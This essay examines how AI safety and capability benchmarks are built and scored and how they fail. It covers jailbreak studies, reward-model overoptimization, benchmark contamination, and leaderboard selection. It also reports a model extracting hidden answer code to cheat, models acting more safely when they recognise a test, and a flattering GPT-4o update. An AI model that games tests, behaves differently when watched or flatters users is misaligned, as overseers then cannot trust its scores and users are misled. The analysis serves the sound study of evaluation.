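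The threshold is exact, but its meaning depends on how MLCommons arrives at the percentage. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for the first full version of the benchmark.

### From hazards to a grade

MLCommons starts with a list of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, hate and breaches of privacy. Ghosh and colleagues name bias and inaccurate medical advice among the gaps in the list. One of the 12 categories does cover medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, but the grader checks for a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true. A chatbot could therefore recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller and pass by adding that the user should see a doctor. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop the list to assess the risk of actual harm.

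Three suppliers then wrote 24,000 prompts. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret so that developers can't train their models on it. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some are written as if by a malicious or vulnerable person who asks directly, and others as if by someone who knows a little about safeguards and gives a false excuse, such as being a safety researcher. None come from real conversations, partly because of privacy. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. This is a reasonable way to catch absurd prompts, but it doesn't measure how often real people ask such things.

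MLCommons tests the chatbot on single prompts with no earlier conversation, so the score doesn't reflect dangers that build up over a long exchange. The score also applies to the whole system, including any filters the developer has added around the model, so it doesn't cover the same model downloaded and run without them.

A group of language models grades the answers, because people couldn't read them all. MLCommons keeps the details of this grader secret too. A developer who had a copy could use it to screen a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

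MLCommons designed the grader to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, and accepted that it would wrongly flag many safe ones. If a share $t$ of the answers is unsafe, and the grader misses a share $a$ of the unsafe answers and flags a share $b$ of the safe ones, the measured failure rate is

$$m = t(1-a) + (1-t)b$$

If 1% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, and the grader misses 10% of those and flags 2% of the safe ones, the measured unsafe rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. With the same grader, a perfectly safe chatbot would score 2%, twenty times the 0.1% limit for an Excellent grade. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system had earned an Excellent for safety. This may be because no chatbot was safe enough, or because the grader flags more than 0.1% of safe answers, in which case even a perfectly safe chatbot could not earn the grade.

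The other four grades are relative. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download and divides the chatbot's failure rate by the higher of their two failure rates. The last column of the table assumes that this reference rate is 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Failure rate if the reference fails 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 1% |
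| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more |

"Good" means about as safe as the best small downloadable models, which MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls a "competitive level of safety" for the present state of the art. If the reference improved from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that stayed at 2% would drop from Good to Fair. MLCommons wants this because it raises the standard as the technology improves. But a buyer who compares this year's grade with last year's needs to know whether the reference changed.

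Ghosh and colleagues point out that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the reference, which reduces their effect on the grades. Some effect remains because false alarms raise both measured failure rates by nearly the same amount, making the two systems look more alike than they are. With the error rates above, a reference that truly fails 1% of the time has a measured failure rate of 2.9%, and a chatbot that truly fails 2% of the time has a measured rate of 3.8%. The chatbot fails twice as often and should be graded Fair, but the measured ratio is only 1.3, so it is graded Good.

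### When users try to get past the safeguards

A person who is refused a harmful answer may try again with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight downloadable models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Their "resilience gap" is the share of answers that were safe for the plain requests minus the share that were safe for the rewritten ones.

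On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but the results varied widely between hazards, as a selection of them shows.

| Hazard | Gap in points | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
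| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Models appear safest on violent crime when requests are plain, but they do about as badly there as in other categories when requests are disguised. Maple and colleagues explain that an attack has the most refusals to overcome on the requests that models refuse most reliably. The plain-request figures come from small samples, however. With 24 prompts per hazard and eight models, 1.56% is three answers out of 192. The true rate could easily be between 0.3% and 4.5%, though even 4.5% is far below the rate under attack.

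The 11.08% also isn't an estimate of the failure rate on the main AILuminate test, let alone in ordinary use. The testers kept only prompts that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, and from these they favoured the ones that most models had handled well. This is a sensible way to find prompts on which an attack could make a difference.

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given disguised answers that the grader couldn't read. Only the first would be a good sign for safety, and the results don't show which happened. For an earlier version of the test, MLCommons reported that all 39 models did worse under attack than their safety ratings. The average gap for text models was 19.8 points, but the new version uses different models,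 prompts, attacks and grading, so its lower figure doesn't show that models improved.

Checked against human judgments, the new grader passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the main test, so nobody can use them to correct the published score. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe answers and 83.6% of unsafe ones must flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, but this one flagged only 18.65% of the answers given under attack. The answers that people judged were probably harder than most, with fewer simple refusals among them. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise and want a better grader for the next version.

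A fixed set of attacks also can't measure what a persistent attacker could do by adapting to one model. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

### Severity times likelihood

A pass rate counts an insult and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. AILuminate's other limits are also common. Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% tested only risks that their designers had defined in advance, and 68% used single exchanges. The reviewers classified the benchmarks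 by hand and describe their counts as indicative, but a few errors would hardly change such large majorities.

They propose using the engineer's definition of risk, severity multiplied by likelihood. Suppose one chatbot fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts, and each failure has a severity of 1. Another fails on only 2, but each failure has a severity of 100. The second chatbot has the higher pass rate, 99.8% against 99%, but its expected harm per prompt is 0.2, twenty times the first chatbot's 0.01.

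Someone has to choose the 100, which raises the same difficulty as choosing weights for the paragraphs of a police decree. For a small benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues took four levels of urgency from an existing clinical assessment tool and used experts' judgments to assign them severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

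A school choosing between the two chatbots should mostly ignore the figure of 14, because its pupils would use only the one it chose. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first would care about it a great deal. Both should treat it cautiously, because the calculation assumes a number of conversations per month and the automated grader agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled judgments. Yu and colleagues call the results illustrative and say the results don't estimate how many teenagers come to harm.

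### A million failures in a billion uses

A failure rate of 0.1% sounds tiny, but over a billion uses it would mean a million failures. The multiplication is correct only if people use the chatbot in the way the test does. Let $q_k$ be the share of real use that consists of requests of kind $k$, let $f_k$ be the failure rate on those requests, and let $N$ be the number of uses. The expected number of failures is

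$$N \sum_k q_k f_k$$

A benchmark score is a similar average, but over the mix of prompts in the test. In AILuminate, each hazard makes up one twelfth of the prompts, and every prompt invites a bad answer. Most people ask chatbots for things like recipes and help with emails. If only one use in a thousand resembled the test prompts, a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures of the kind the test measures, rather than the million expected if every use resembled them.

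Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often that category appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They did this for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The last column below gives the result of their formula with their inputs, scaled to a billion requests.

| Category | Refusal rate on the test | Share of real requests | Failures per billion requests |
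|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.5 million |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9 million |

The review's own table puts violence well above sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. The refusal rates are all between 80% and 98%, but the expected failures differ by a factor of about 800, mainly because some subjects are much more common than others.

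The model failed to refuse 2.2% of the test prompts about self-harm (see the self-harm row). Only about 500,000 of a billion requests would concern self-harm, so the estimate is about 11,000 failures. Applying the 2.2% rate to all billion requests would give 22 million, which is 2,000 times as many.

Even the figure of 11,000 holds only if real messages about self-harm are as difficult as the test prompts. Benchmark designers often choose hard cases, because a test that every model passes can't help anyone improve a model. Suppose that a tenth of the 500,000 messages are as hard as the test, and that the model fails on 2.2% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would then fail on 1,100 hard messages and 450 easier ones, or 1,550 in total.

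The estimate could also be too low. A model that handles a single message well may do worse an hour into a conversation, when a distressed person has mentioned the subject only indirectly. Refusing can also be the wrong response. A chatbot that turns away a teenager who says she has been hurting herself would score well on refusals but lose points on the mental-health benchmark for showing too little empathy or understanding. To estimate the number of people at risk, a developer would need clinicians to judge the answers in a random sample of real conversations, including long ones.

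### Separating safety from general ability

A model may also score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it is better at answering questions. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how often this happened among the models of the time. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave each model a general capability score. They took its results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge, put them on a common scale, and combined them using the weights that captured the most variation between models. For the 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests.

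They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, $\rho$ is 0.9. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The table shows some of the results for chat models, with every score arranged so that higher means safer.

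| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
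| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. For TruthfulQA, squaring the correlation gives a rough estimate that general ability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the models' ranks. The remaining third could reflect a separate tendency to tell the truth, but it also includes noise.

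The bottom rows show more about how scores relate to danger. As models became more capable, they generally did better on TruthfulQA and worse on WMDP, because they knew more about biology, chemistry and hacking. A developer that published only its TruthfulQA scores could report steady progress on safety while its models became more useful to someone planning an attack. This divergence could occur even if every published score were accurate.

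A benchmark's correlation with capability doesn't by itself show whether the benchmark is good. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept this and object mainly to describing the improvement as safety research, since it would probably have come anyway as models grew. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, either, because random scores would have a correlation of about zero with capability and would measure nothing.

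The sample was also small. Even if the 26 models had been unrelated, a correlation would have to reach about 0.39 for a conventional test to distinguish it from chance, and many of the models came from the same few families. The 0.33 correlation for bias in decisions could therefore be due to chance, or it could reflect a moderate relationship that the sample was too small to establish.

A benchmark's relation to capability can change, so the 2024 results may not describe current models. In those results, more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. In the 2026 tests by Maple and colleagues, the three small models had an average resilience gap of about 21 points, which means the five large ones averaged about zero. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, and a resilience gap differs from a jailbreak score. But the result is a good reason to keep rechecking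 the correlations as training methods change, as Ren and colleagues recommended.

### What the designers expect and what they hear

Benchmark designers know about many of these problems. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) began with a list of issues that the creators of MLCommons' first safety benchmark had noticed in their own work. It began with these issues because each could give people a false sense of safety.

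Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had designed safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia. The designers hoped AI developers would use benchmarks to measure progress and compare models. One also hoped benchmarks would help hold companies accountable. But the designers often didn't know whether anyone was using their benchmarks. One had posted his online and presented it at a conference, but still couldn't tell whether any developer had adopted it.

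The participants didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. The companies they described relied on internal testing, user logs and complaints, and kept changing their methods as new problems appeared. Only one of the five designers regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had no plans to, because updating takes time and money and they had little evidence that anyone would benefit.

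The study had only five participants, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, so it can't show how common any of this is. It does suggest that companies make decisions using evidence outsiders rarely see, while the benchmarks outsiders use to judge them may have little influence on those decisions. One participant thought publishing a good score mostly let a company say "oh, my product is okay."

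Designers also disagreed about what to do when human judges disagree. One, who works on mental health, held repeated training sessions and group discussions because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. Another thought a benchmark should record the disagreement, since people in different countries can reasonably see different things as harmful stereotypes. A single pass rate can't show that disagreement, because somebody has to choose one verdict for each answer before counting the passes.

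### What benchmarks are good for

A fixed test is much better for comparing a model with its previous version than for predicting harm. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot and its failures on 12,000 prompts rise from 120 (1%) to 180 (1.5%). Chance would typically produce a difference of about 17, so a rise of 60 is strong evidence that the update damaged a safeguard. On 264 prompts, the same change in rate would be from about three failures to four, which could not be distinguished from chance.

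This comparison doesn't require the prompts to resemble real use. It doesn't require a perfect grader either, because most of the grader's mistakes will affect both versions equally unless the update changes the style of the answers. A chatbot that starts writing longer replies might confuse the grader more often without becoming less safe, so someone should read a sample of the new failures before the developer withdraws the update.

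The test is also easy to repeat. Los Angeles County would have to send people to count its treatment beds again, but a developer can run the same prompts through the same automated grader after every change. The developer can't ask clinicians to review thousands of conversations each time, so a sensible one would use the benchmark to decide when to ask for their review.

Results for separate hazards are also useful to buyers. A company making a homework helper for children will care about sexual content, which a company making software for novelists may want its chatbot to write. Ghosh and colleagues therefore report a grade for each hazard, and a buyer can learn more from those than from the overall grade. But with 1,000 prompts per hazard instead of 12,000, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% is a change from 10 failures to 15, which could easily be chance.

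## What happens to AI scores when systems are trained and selected on them

A developer that runs a benchmark after every update will soon choose updates by their scores, and may later train a model directly to score well. Either practice puts the score under the kind of pressure Goodhart described. Researchers can study this process in AI by repeating it under controlled conditions, which they can't do with a police department.

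### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing for a proxy (a measure that stands in for a goal) can stop the proxy from tracking the goal.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | A developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the top scorer, which owes part of its lead to chance |
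| Extremal | Very high scores lie outside the range where the proxy followed the goal | Raters preferred fuller answers, so a model trained on their ratings writes three pages in reply to a simple question |
| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that doesn't affect the goal | A developer trains a model on a test's own answers, so the score rises but the model's skill doesn't |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | A coding model rewarded for passing tests finds the stored answer instead of writing the program |

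The four often occur together. Campbell's law belongs mainly in the last row.

Regressional failure happens with any inexact measure, but it is usually the mildest. Suppose the proxy $\hat X$ equals the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected quality of something that scores $\hat x$ is

$$E[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

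If the noise varies as much as the quality, a model that scores 4 points above the mean is on average only 2 points better than the mean. The buyer gets a worse model than the score suggested, but a higher score still indicates a better model.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that higher scores tend to mean worse models among the top scorers if very large scoring errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality. A developer might not discover this from a few hundred ordinary answers, because these errors are rare until someone starts selecting for high scores.

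### Rewards that rise after quality has peaked

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer optimizes too heavily for that score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as the better. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against a small reward model. At every stage they could also check the gold model's score, which the experiment defined as the true reward.

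The experiments used two methods to raise the small reward model's score, a proxy for the true reward. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the true reward rose, peaked and fell.

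For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the true reward well:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ governs how quickly the reward rises, and $\beta$ how strongly it later turns down. The curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, is zero, which means

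$$\log d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1$$

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the true reward peaks at about 0.74 when $\log d = 2$, or $d \approx 7.4$. The table gives further values from the same model. Its last column is based on an assumed rise of 0.35 in the proxy score for each unit of $d$, since Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores grew roughly in a straight line.

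| $d$ | Divergence ($d^2$) | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.44 | 5.3 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 | 7.0 |

By the last row, all the benefit of training is gone, yet the proxy score is nearly three times what it was when the benefit peaked. A developer who saw only the proxy scores would have no reason to stop training.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to extremal failure. As training continues, the language model's answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and the reward model judges them less accurately. Larger reward models and more data postponed the downturn, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less than a smaller one, but peaked at almost the same divergence.

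Retraining the reward model on fresh judgments should also help. If the developer does this at regular intervals, so that training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, the formula predicts an extra true reward of $\beta d \log k$. In the example, retraining once, halfway to $d = 15$, would raise the final reward from 0.44 to 1.48. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each retraining, which the researchers did not test.

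The experiment leaves out two problems that could make things worse. First, human raters sometimes choose answers that only look right, so even a perfect copy of their choices would favor some wrong answers. Second, more capable systems might manipulate a reward model strategically. The language models of 2022 were too weak to do this, so Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their curves to more capable systems.

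Later work confirmed the general shape in other settings, including some newer training methods that learn directly from people's choices and so have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward. Correcting for the length of answers, an obvious remedy for rambling, didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

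The 2022 study had no clear rule for how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, and only if $K$ is large enough not to be the limit. Increasing $K$ well beyond $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

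They tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward models about equally well, so it is less certain that growth follows a square root than that it is slow. Their "gold" judge was again a model, and they selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model.

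### A proxy that leaves something out

A reward model is meant to capture everything people like about an answer, but a benchmark usually covers only a few of the things that matter. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed what happens when a machine optimises such a partial list.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being, but tells the system to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure. Screen space and users' attention are limited, so more of one quantity means less of another. The example represents this by limiting the sum of the four quantities' squares to 100.

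Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of variety and well-being, and that none can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because the system had been producing too little revenue and engagement. Later, the system sacrifices variety and well-being for ever smaller gains in both, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start.

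Their general theorem is harsher. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push the true total below any level one cares to name. But it needs several assumptions:

- Improving one thing without limit eventually means sacrificing another, and at some point the trade stops being worthwhile.
- At least one omitted thing can get bad enough to outweigh the gains. (In the table it can't, because well-being stops at zero.)
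- The machine keeps optimising until it has got as much as it can of the proxy.
- Nobody changes the proxy along the way.

The last two assumptions are the easiest to challenge, because developers stop training and revise their tests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designer can avoid the loss if the machine leaves the things the proxy omits unchanged. The designer can also keep gaining by regularly replacing the proxy with whatever currently matters most, provided that the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with the replacement. For example, a chatbot trained only to refuse harmful requests could become useless for honest questions about medicine, but a developer who noticed could add helpfulness to the score.

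*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves a similar worst-case result. However small the allowed mismatch between a proxy and what people value, some proxy within that margin leads to catastrophe when optimised hard enough. The proof uses a rather unnatural proxy, though, and the most natural ones within a strict margin may well be safe. These theorems are a good reason not to trust a high score merely because the measure was nearly right, but they don't show how likely a particular benchmark is to fail.

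### Test questions in the training data

Causal failure can happen unintentionally when a public test's questions and answers end up in a model's training data. The clearest recent evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. For each problem, a model gets a description of a bug and an old version of the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting its own results. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. One is contamination, which means that test material was in the training data. When auditors questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced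 details of some problems or their official solutions, in places word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter whose name wasn't in the problem description, but GPT-5.2 referred in its written reasoning to that parameter and the software version that introduced it.

The other reason is faulty grading. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never gave, and others checked for fixes that the description didn't mention.

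That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set, even if the other 362 were all sound. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score was already close to that. Because memorised answers raise a score and unfair tests lower it, nobody can tell from the total alone whether 80.9% was too high or too low.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review using AI agents with a final human judgment found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a separate team of engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some faults made tasks unfairly hard, and others let incomplete work pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, letting incomplete work pass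 was the fault the engineers named most often.

With an 80.3% pass rate, the model passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks. The other passes may be due to lucky guesses, remembered answers or the engineers judging some tasks too severely.

Others also found problems with the test. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower category than broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use, but here it criticised one test it had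 made and another it had endorsed.

These audits cover capability benchmarks, so they don't show that safety benchmarks are equally contaminated. They still matter for safety because OpenAI uses capability results when it decides how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs. A low capability score suggests less danger, so a test that rejects correct work would make a model look safer than it is.

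### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer can also gain from selection without training on the test. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then submitted their own variants to the real leaderboard and found that choosing the best score gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

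Regressional failure occurs when a model is selected for a high score that is partly due to chance. If ten equally good models have scores with normally distributed random error, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true score. Picking the best of ten versions is ordinary product development and may give the customer a better chatbot, but publishing the score used to pick the winner is a mistake. A second round of votes on the winner alone would remove the bias.

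The leaderboard measures popularity, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1% on harmful prompts, and tests each version on 264 prompts, the number in the jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues. If the failures are independent, each version has a 7% chance of a perfect score, and the chance that at least one of the ten gets one is about 52%. The developer could then release that version and truthfully report that it had no failures on the test.

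### Eleven hours or more than 270

Even one model's score on one test can depend on how the testers count one kind of answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of doing the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

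| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model and the same attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. If a model passes more than half of even the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond them, and a few changed results can change the estimate a lot. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

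An attempt in which the model cheated can be counted as a failure, counted as a success, or dropped, and none of these rules is obviously right. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with programming it didn't do, although that figure might be relevant to someone worried about what a system can get hold of by any means. Dropping such attempts could inflate the score, because models may cheat more on the tasks they find hardest.

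By the usual rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February. A headline could truthfully have used either that comparison or a horizon of nearly seven working weeks. METR published all three values and called none of them robust. It relied mainly on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

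The figures also depend on METR catching the cheating. Any attempt it missed counted as an honest success in all three rows.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise safety tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It can arise because tests often have artificial features, such as a convenient opportunity to misbehave.

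Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions a test. This count can miss unstated awareness. It can also include idle suspicion, so a careful study would check how often the same remarks appear in ordinary use. A model that mentions tests equally often in both settings can't tell them apart.

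In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model's reasoning treated situations as tests had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They had also trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But when they varied whether the model's reasoning treated a situation as a test, the model took fewer covert actions when it did and more when it didn't. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested accounted for part of the improvement.

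Let $a$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $u$ its rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't recognise the test, and $v$ its rate when it does. The measured rate is

$$m = (1-a)u + av$$

If $u$ is 10% and $v$ is 2%, a rise in $a$ from 2% to 20.6% lowers the measured rate of bad behaviour from 9.8% to 8.4%. This is a fall of about 15%, but the model would be no safer for users outside a test.

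The same formula limits how much of the drop awareness can explain. For awareness alone to cut the rate from 13% to 0.4%, the model would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests and take no covert actions in any of them. That seems unlikely, so the training probably did reduce covert actions to some extent. The test results can't establish how much of that reduction would carry over to real use.

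In 2026, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but its post gives no rate to compare with the 20.6%. METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch and report overt cheating, it would probably also notice worse tendencies. METR would be more worried by a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. To find out, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

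## AI developers' safety reports compared with later events

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, although the update had generally done well in the company's tests. Whether an episode like this counts against a test depends on what the test was for. A car's brake failure, for example, doesn't discredit the emissions test it passed. A fair comparison presents the figure, its date and the test conditions alongside the later event. The event counts against the figure only if the developer had presented the figure as covering that kind of event, or had encouraged readers to think so.

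### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was flattering users and, more worryingly, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

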